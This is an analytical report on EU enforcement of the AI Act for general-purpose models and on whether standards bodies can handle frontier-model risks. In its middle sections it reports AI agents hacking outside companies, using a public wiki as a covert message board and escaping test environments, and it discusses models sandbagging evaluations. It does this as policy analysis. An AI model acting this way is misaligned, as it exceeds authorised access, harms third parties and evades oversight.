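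Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU or require the provider to withdraw or recall it. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers its own remedies. The Commission can then make those remedies binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

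Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The caps are higher under the EU's data protection law (4%) and its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (6%).

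Christoph gives a lower cap on fines, of 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore a request or refuse access to a model. That appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets one cap for all these cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Article 101 also covers false, incomplete and misleading answers. The maximum fine is therefore the same for misleading the Office about safety tests as for never running them.

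### What signing changes

The AI Office mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, while other companies have to show compliance by their own means. The European Commission therefore expects signatories to submit Safety and Security Frameworks and Model Reports, and other companies to submit a report on how they intend to comply.

Suppose the Office wants to know whether a company could stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. The code lists isolated environments among its security measures, so the Office can ask a signatory to show that it has them or something equally effective. A company that has not signed would have to explain what level of security it considers adequate under Article 55, and why, before the Office could check whether it had reached that level.

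The Commission has promised signatories a lighter burden and more legal certainty (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*). Signing may also lower a fine, since Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets the amount.

However, a signatory has also given the Office a detailed list of commitments to check. If it fails to meet one, the Office can identify the failure more easily than at a company that made none. Although OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, the Commission has asked the most questions about their safety incidents.

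### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Regnier said the requests had two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency.

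The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Euractiv reports that there were more than 30 such developers. Few companies have models with systemic risk, so most of the recipients probably got no safety questions.

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but she did not name them. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, confirms that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. According to Virkkunen, the Commission wanted to know:

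- how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety advice from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Office did not send requests to every provider, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. In May, Christoph had said the Office might begin by sending routine requests to all signatories, which would show early on where companies were falling short of the code, or might wait for a specific failure. It chose something in between and started mainly with the companies it knew least about. That was a sensible use of a small staff, but it meant the Office did not get answers to the same questions from every signatory.

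### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic happened over the summer, as the EU moved from voluntary cooperation to enforcement. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Euronext, officials said that both providers had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, and that the Commission might follow up more formally.

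More cases emerged in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On 11 September, researchers published details of an attack in May by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Regnier said the same day that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

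The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but Regnier would not say when it arrived. Cornelißen cites reporting in The Next Web that OpenAI's leadership knew about the case for weeks before confirming it publicly. The code's longest deadline for a first report is 15 days, so a report filed in September could have been late. But the deadlines apply only if the model caused one of the harms the code lists, and messages on a wiki may not have caused any of them.

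In October, the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient. This account comes from *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a report by Euronews.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November report by the news site Rapporteur that the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. It is unclear whether this was a new round of questions or the one from October. The table shows which commitments in the code the Commission's known questions mainly concern.

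| Subject of the question | Reported in | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft of a model | August | 6 (security) |
| Access for outside evaluators | August | 3 (risk analysis) |
| Monitoring of a model after release | August | 3 (risk analysis) |
| Number of incidents, and where they affected the EU | November | 9 (serious incidents) |
| Changes to risk assessment since the incidents | November | 3 and 4 (risk analysis and acceptance) |
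| Changes to safety and security practices | November | 5 and 6 (safeguards and security) |
| Reports that new models are harder to monitor | November | 7 (Model Report) |

In August the Commission asked how companies protect their models, and in November it asked what OpenAI and Anthropic had changed after that protection failed. The November questions are a better test of whether a company follows its framework in practice.

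### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the provider puts it on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers argue this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

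The wording of the exemption gives a company little help if it was testing a model that it already sold in the EU. The company has a stronger argument for the exemption if the model was unreleased, though an attack on another company's servers is hard to describe as ordinary research.

The code asks signatories to manage risks during development as well, so OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that the Office has no authority over their tests. But if a court decided that the Act did not cover a test, the Commission probably could not fine a company for breaking the code during that test.

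Even then, the Office could use what happened. If a model attacked outside systems in a test, the provider has to consider that behaviour when it assesses the risks of releasing the model or continuing to sell it. The November questions about changes to risk assessment fit this approach because they concern what the companies did afterwards.

### Staff and scientific advice

*Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) reports that the AI Office had about 85 staff in December 2024, only about 30 of whom worked specifically on implementing the AI Act. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, wanted more than 200 people in two of the Office's units by the end of 2025. He pointed out that the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute already had over 150 staff, although it had no AI law to enforce.

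The Office struggled to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two of its staff had left for the British institute that year. The institute had started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. In November 2025 the Office planned to hire another 53 people (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*), but for additional tasks. The Omnibus has since made the Office responsible for many AI systems as well, including those whose provider also made the underlying model.

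By June 2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen said that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which suits that summer's incidents. It is less clear how many can run a demanding evaluation of a model's biological or persuasive abilities.

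Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030. Christoph explains that this figure covers only the supervision of general-purpose models, so it is fairer to compare it with the safety unit than with the Office's total of 140. The safety unit has about a quarter of the recommended number. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than that suggests, because staff elsewhere in the Office handle matters such as copyright. Pour Demain's estimate may also be high, since it campaigns for stricter enforcement.

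Outside experts fill part of the gap. In June 2026 the Commission appointed the 60 members of the Scientific Panel (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They advise on how to evaluate models and can warn the Office about systemic risks. Most work in academia, and they serve for two years in a personal capacity. The Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself.

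Two panel members, Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, led the drafting of the code's safety chapter. They know its aims better than almost anyone, though they may be slower to see its faults.

The Office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who supports its work on testing models. It has sought contractors to help evaluate AI agents, among other things. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. A small regulator may learn more from an employee who knows which test result a company left out than from the company's documentation.

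### Complaints about speed and self-assessment

In November 2026, Pour Demain and two other organisations wrote an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to follow its information requests with the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that EU bodies including the Agency for Fundamental Rights have also called for strong enforcement.

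In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and says that the AI Office may use its formal powers where these are not enough. The Commission has held such dialogues since 2025. In September, Regnier rejected the idea that the Act exists only on paper, saying that it was "fully enforced".

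The AI Office has not been slow by EU standards. It sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

A different weakness of the preference for dialogue is that outsiders cannot tell what the talks have achieved. Christoph warned that if the talks produced only vague assurances, providers would conclude that the Office wanted to avoid confrontation. Binding commitments under Article 93 would be a middle course. For example, OpenAI could promise specific changes to its test environments, and the Commission could hold the company to them without first proving a breach.

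Martino Lena makes the more basic criticism that the Office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the Act. Companies also largely decide who may test their models. Anthropic, for instance, chose not to give the British institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and days later its chief executive committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company.

The open letter similarly argues that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

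Regnier answered in September that the Commission can assess models itself. Article 92 does let the Office avoid relying on the companies' definitions. For example, it could run the same biology test, with the same comparison group, on several companies' models and publish a comparison without confidential details. Until it runs such tests, it has to rely largely on measures the companies chose. Some independent testing is possible, since the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

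Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Officials could then see a test fail as it happened instead of reading about it in a report. But even two people at each of 15 companies would take up 30 of the safety unit's 40 or so staff.

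## Whether formal standards bodies can handle frontier-model risks

In 2023, people proposing regulation of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, commonly expected some standard-setting process to supply the detailed safety rules. This left open who would run the process and what kind of rules it could produce. A year later, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), people seemed to agree that standards mattered for frontier safety, but it was often unclear what they meant by "standards" or which type they needed.

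JTC 21 is writing the harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, and thirteen appointed experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

### The two routes side by side

| | Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | Code of practice for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Request of May 2023 | Opening plenary in late September 2024 |
| Time to first public draft | 29 months (EN 18286) | 1.5 months |
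| Time to published text | 38 months (EN 18286) | 9 months |
| Time to the Commission's approval | 41 months (EN 18286) | 10 months |
| Delay | 14 months for EN 18286; almost 18 months by October 2026 for the rest, which were still unfinished | 10 weeks |
| Participants | 200 to 300 experts, depending on the count, and over 1,000 in national committees | 13 authors and about 1,000 to 1,400 other participants |
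| Openness | Drafters' names and minutes confidential; drafts open to comment at the enquiry | Authors named; three drafts published |
| Legal force | Presumption of conformity | Recognised way to show compliance, without a presumption |
| Revision | New draft and new national vote | AI Office proposes an update, which signatories can decline |

EN 18286 took 41 months from the Commission's request to its citation. The code took ten months to reach the equivalent point, when the AI Office and the AI Board found it adequate. Measured to publication instead, the standard took 38 months and the code about nine. The standard took roughly four times as long on either measure.

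The starting dates exaggerate the gap. The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the Act entered into force, while the code's drafters had a final law from the start. EN 18286 took 26 months to reach citation, counted from the Act's entry into force in August 2024. The code took 12 months, counted from the public consultation of July 2024 instead of the plenary. On those dates, the standard took just over twice as long.

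Both texts also missed their deadlines. The code was due in seven months and took nine, about a third longer. CEN and CENELEC had 23 months and needed almost 38 for their first standard, over 60% longer. That standard, EN 18286, was still quick by European norms. The Commission puts the average at six years and hopes that a reform it proposed in October 2026 will cut this to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

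Comparing dates misses some differences between the two processes. JTC 21 has to deliver a linked set of standards, whereas the code is one document. The code could also leave hard choices to providers, such as the size of a safety margin. JTC 21 has less freedom to do that, because the Commission checks whether a standard's wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. Much of the code's safety chapter would probably fail that check, and a code that had to pass it would have taken longer to write.

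The comparison has a more basic limit because the Commission has never asked a standards body to write rules for frontier models. In *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben (2025), described the committee's standards as covering all types of AI at a late stage of the value chain, and the code as covering only generative AI at an early stage. The delays at JTC 21 therefore show how a committee coped with recruitment tools and medical devices, and are indirect evidence of how one would cope with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

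### Speed, expertise and secrecy

Formal standards bodies work by consensus, which is slow even on familiar subjects. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and reported that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Over 36 months, a company that follows the code would normally send the AI Office about six updates on the risks of its most capable models.

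Some interviewees thought that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further. Many participants could not attend regularly, so new members kept joining the discussions and reopening points the others had nearly agreed on. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

ISO and IEC have faster procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a specification it has already written. Roberts and Ziosi think these are still too slow for AI and warn that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the result. Project leaders at JTC 21 made a similar objection to the small drafting group of October 2025.

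Standards committees also seem to lack people who test frontier models for a living. Interviewees said that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards work. These companies have no tradition of taking part and little reason to start. Railway companies need a common gauge so that their trains can run on each other's tracks, but an AI company can sell its model whether or not its safety tests match a competitor's.

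That reason would weaken if the Commission requested a harmonised standard, because the standard would affect how the AI Office judges a company's tests. OpenAI and its competitors would then probably send people to the committee. The committee would have the opposite problem, because it would depend on the companies whose conduct it was trying to regulate.

Secrecy would be harder to overcome. A company may tell the AI Office in confidence how users defeated its filters, but it has little reason to tell a committee that includes its competitors' employees. The code's chairs could weigh what each company told them and decide for themselves, whereas a working group that needs consensus has to discuss the evidence together.

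A published test can lose its value. If a standard contained the questions that reveal whether a model knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, developers could train the model to do badly on them. The questions might also help an attacker. The standard could instead describe the method while a trusted laboratory keeps the questions secret, but somebody would have to choose and supervise the laboratory.

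### Whether laboratories can repeat the tests

Standards bodies usually wait until a technology has settled. Hallensleben wrote in an article that standardisation of generative AI was still at an early stage because it depends on a certain level of technical maturity.

Tests for frontier models are not yet that mature. Bisconti and Galisai point out that benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks developers use to compare models, often reward superficial patterns instead of general ability. Small changes in the data can sharply reduce performance. With large language models, harmful behaviour can also depend on how the prompts and available tools interact, so a single score is an unreliable basis for a decision.

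One proposal is to look for stable results instead of identical outputs. Laboratories would report how much their results vary between runs and types of hardware, and providers would supply a test environment where others could repeat the work.

Suppose two laboratories test whether a model can break into a practice network. One sees it succeed in 6 of 20 attempts (30%) and the other in 9 of 20 (45%). Chance alone could easily produce that gap. If each had made 400 attempts and found the same rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and they would have to look for a difference in their methods. A standard could set a minimum number of attempts and require laboratories to report the uncertainty in their results. Testing would be expensive if each attempt took several hours.

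Consistent results can still be wrong. If a model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, every laboratory will get the same reassuring score. A reproducibility rule would not catch this, so a standard would also need a way to check whether testers had brought out the model's full abilities.

Research on robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change, shows how much a test depends on its context. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the kidney cancer study, researchers altered images to fool the network, using six attack methods at three strengths each. In the tuberculosis study, researchers trained the network on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and also tested it on American ones.

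Both studies measured the drop in the same performance score, but the kidney study tested how well a network resists an attacker, while the tuberculosis study tested how well one performs on new patients. If a standard required only "robustness testing", a manufacturer could choose whichever kind of test its product was more likely to pass.

A general-purpose model can be used in far more contexts than a disease detector. Tamponi and colleagues found that existing and planned robustness standards were not specific enough and largely did not cover general-purpose models. They propose general standards for principles and vocabulary, and narrower ones that identify the relevant disturbances and tests in each field. Bisconti and Galisai want a similar division by sector. Frontier models do not belong to a single sector, so their narrower standards could be divided by type of risk instead, for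 example with one for biological tests and another for cyber tests.

Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. EN 18286 took eight and a half months just to get from the start of its enquiry to adoption. A benchmark that looked demanding in a standard's enquiry draft could be too easy by the time the standard appeared.

They therefore suggest that the standards bodies maintain an online repository of current methods, to which providers can propose additions. The additions would remain purely informative until the next official update, so they would help providers find better tests without giving those tests legal force. If the standard instead obliged providers to use whatever the repository recommended, the repository's managers could change a legal benchmark without a national vote or the Commission's assessment.

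### Standards for processes and evidence

The case for using standards bodies is stronger when they specify how a company must plan, record and justify its work but leave the choice of test open. Roberts and Ziosi recommend this division, with formal bodies concentrating on "trailing-edge" issues, where practice is well established, and cooperating with more agile organisations on "leading-edge" ones, such as methods for evaluating the newest models.

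EN 18286 fits their recommendation. It covers a familiar subject, sets no performance limits and was the first of the requested standards to be ready.

Risk management may also be suitable for formal standards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) says that risk standards from fields such as aviation and medical devices have well-developed terms and practices that companies' own safety frameworks lack. The standards on AI risk are less useful for frontier models because they were designed before general-purpose models became common and change less often than companies' frameworks.

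Researchers have begun to adapt existing risk management guidance. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) builds on ISO/IEC 23894 and a framework from the US standards agency NIST to give developers of such models a list of practices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) follows the stages of ISO's general risk management standard and finds that developers and researchers have so far made comparatively little use of established risk management methods in frontier AI.

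*Open Problems* also draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, a definition close to the AI Act's. Not every international text therefore has the mismatch that ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, which protects a company's own objectives.

The table applies the division between process and judgement to some of the duties in the code.

| Subject | What a standard could specify now | What it would probably have to leave open |
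|---|---|---|
| Tests of biological uplift | The comparison group, the sample size and how to report uncertainty | How much uplift is acceptable |
| Tests of hacking ability | The number of attempts, the tools available and how to count refusals | Which tasks best predict a real attack |
| Protection against theft | Device registers, encryption and access logs | Whether a company must be able to resist a foreign intelligence service |
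| Responsibility within the company | Who manages, monitors and audits the risk | How cautious the company should be |

A standard of this kind would reduce the problem GovAI found with biological evaluations, whose results are hard to compare because companies use different baselines. It would also stay valid when a better test appeared.

One objection is that a company can follow a process without making its model safer. Tamponi and colleagues warn that very general standards leave so much to interpretation that they could lead to superficial compliance. This risk depends on how much evidence the standard demands. A company can easily meet a requirement to "evaluate the model appropriately" on paper. Doing so without the actual work is much harder if the company must publish the comparison group, the number of attempts and every change to the test after the first results.

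The other objection is that a process standard avoids the most important decision, which is how much risk to accept. This seems to be normal practice. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) observes that European standards processes typically avoid settling hard normative questions. Roberts and Ziosi mention an international technical report that treats bias as a special kind of accuracy problem and does not deal directly with fairness.

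Numerical limits written for one legal system also tend to work poorly in others. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If an employer accepts 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 76%, so the process needs a closer look. One interviewee said that deploying a system under a standard that followed this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom.

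Frontier risks may be somewhat easier in this respect than fairness, the case study in those interviews. People disagree deeply about what a fair hiring process is, but hardly anyone disputes that a biological attack would be a disaster. They could therefore agree more easily on what to measure than on what probability of an attack to tolerate. A standards committee can help with the measurement, but legislators or the Commission would have a better claim to set the limit.

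### National votes, legal certainty and independence

The slow procedure produces a broad consensus that a small group of appointed experts cannot. Hallensleben describes standardisation as producing both the visible documents and a consensus of "all relevant stakeholders", which gives the documents legitimacy. The committee has to reconcile, for instance, European companies with foreign ones and the people who build AI with the people who use it.

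A public enquiry and a vote by national bodies would give the potential victims of an attack at least an indirect say in the rules for frontier models, which is a strong argument for using formal standards bodies. But national standards bodies don't represent the public as a parliament does, and those who can afford to take part have more influence. One interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that big technology companies pay some specialists to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while experts from civil society struggle to find five.

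The same slides by Hallensleben, who chairs the committee, list "attempts to re-negotiate the AI Act through standards" among its challenges and mention participants who put their own interests ahead of a timely compromise. These criticisms are notable because a chair has every reason to present the process well. A standard on frontier models would attract at least as much of this behaviour, since more money is at stake.

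The advantage of harmonised standards that companies would notice most is legal certainty, but it could also protect companies that rely on a bad test. If the Commission cited a standard with a particular biology test, and researchers then showed that dangerous models could pass it, a company that had followed the standard would keep its presumption of conformity until the AI Office disproved its compliance or the Commission restricted the citation. For the toy standard and the wave rollers, the restriction took about twenty months. Under the code, the AI Office can question the test immediately, and the company has to defend it.

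This is another reason to keep specific tests out of a frontier standard. A presumption that a company has kept proper records would do little damage if a test proved flawed, because the records would help officials find the flaw.

Using a standards body would also leave the AI Office with less control over the rules it enforces, because outside experts would write the text and national bodies would vote on it.

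However, the separation is only partial, because the Commission still requests, monitors and approves the standards. Hallensleben lists "intensive participation and input of AI Office in JTC21" as a remedy for disagreements about what the Act requires. Standards bodies would provide a check on the Office through their votes, but they would hardly be independent of it.

### Turning the code into a standard

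If the Commission follows the plan Bertuzzi reported and learns from the code first, a standards committee would start with a text that companies had used for several years and evidence of where it failed.

The Commission could convert the code into standards in stages, because Article 40 limits the presumption of conformity to the duties that a standard covers. It could first request standards for the parts where practice has settled. Commitment 8, on responsibility for risk inside the company, looks like a good candidate. The Commission's October 2026 report on that commitment found the greatest need for clarification in the measure that allocates responsibilities. Standards committees have plenty of experience with organisational rules of this kind. Incident reports and the format of Model Reports would also be suitable.

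A standard for detecting loss of control would be premature, because a standards committee would have no settled method to write down.

Converting the code into a harmonised standard, rather than making the code itself stricter, risks weakening its measures. The code's thirteen authors could keep a demanding measure over a company's objections, but a standards committee might have to soften it to reach consensus, and the softer text would have greater legal force. Article 55(2) of the AI Act also lets providers rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published. If the first standard covered only one subject, the Commission would have to make clear that providers could still use the code for everything else.

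Meanwhile, the Commission has chosen a code for another technical subject, the requirement that providers of systems that generate text, images or audio mark the output so that machines can recognise it as artificial. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC does not cover this marking, and the technical specifications have to come from a separate code on transparency. The Commission evidently still sees codes as useful where the law needs detail quickly.

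### Common specifications and faster documents

Common specifications would have the legal force of a standard but could be written faster, because the Commission controls the text. The Commission cannot yet adopt them for general-purpose models because it has not first requested a standard.

Common specifications would also combine the weaknesses of both routes. The Commission would be writing binding benchmarks for companies it supervises and would have to amend them whenever the tests changed. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), adds that copyright questions remain unresolved and that extending common specifications to more laws before the planned reform of standardisation could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

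Technical specifications from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are more promising. They are faster to produce than a full European standard and need less agreement. They would suit test methods that experts consider useful but not yet mature. But under current law they are only guidance, and a company that follows them gets no presumption of conformity.

The reform proposed in October 2026 could change that. According to EUbusiness, it would allow "interim deliverables" to support conformity while a full standard is being prepared. The Commission could also make more use of specifications written elsewhere, and other standards organisations could contribute to the technical work where a need is urgent or highly specialised, as the need for model evaluation seems to be.

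Whether the reform helps will depend on its safeguards, because a consortium of AI companies could write an evaluation method in a few months, but the same companies would have to pass it. Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal. Even a four-year average would be far too slow for a test of dangerous capabilities, so the interim documents matter more for frontier models than the shorter average does.

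### International standards and the work under way

AI companies sell the same models in many countries, so an international standard would save them from running different tests for each regulator. But unless it also became a cited European standard, it would have no legal status under EU law, and companies have been slow to adopt international AI standards voluntarily. Some have begun to apply ISO/IEC 42001, which the interviewees in Roberts and Ziosi considered an exception.

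*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports one researcher's argument that government AI safety institutes' expertise would let them write evaluation standards faster than the joint ISO and IEC committee, although others may see the institutes as less legitimate. A partnership could address both speed and legitimacy, with the standards body defining what evidence a company must produce and the institutes keeping the test methods up to date.

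The history of the internet gives some support for replacing the older bodies altogether. ISO tried to write internet standards but lost out to newer organisations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that AI safety would follow the same pattern. Companies wanted common internet standards because their networks could not connect without them. Safety standards mainly protect other people, so companies have less reason to make them strict unless a government or a customer insists.

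Some standards bodies have begun work on general-purpose models, but mostly on related subjects. ISO and IEC are adding terms for advanced AI to their vocabulary standard. The IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, is preparing criteria for evaluating large language models. Roberts and Ziosi discuss both projects for their possible effect on fairness. As they describe them, neither tests whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

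They also found that the ISO and IEC committees on AI already had formal links to two organisations from outside the traditional system, the Partnership on AI and the benchmark developer MLCommons. The committees' links to the safety institutes, which were developing methods for evaluating models, appeared weak.
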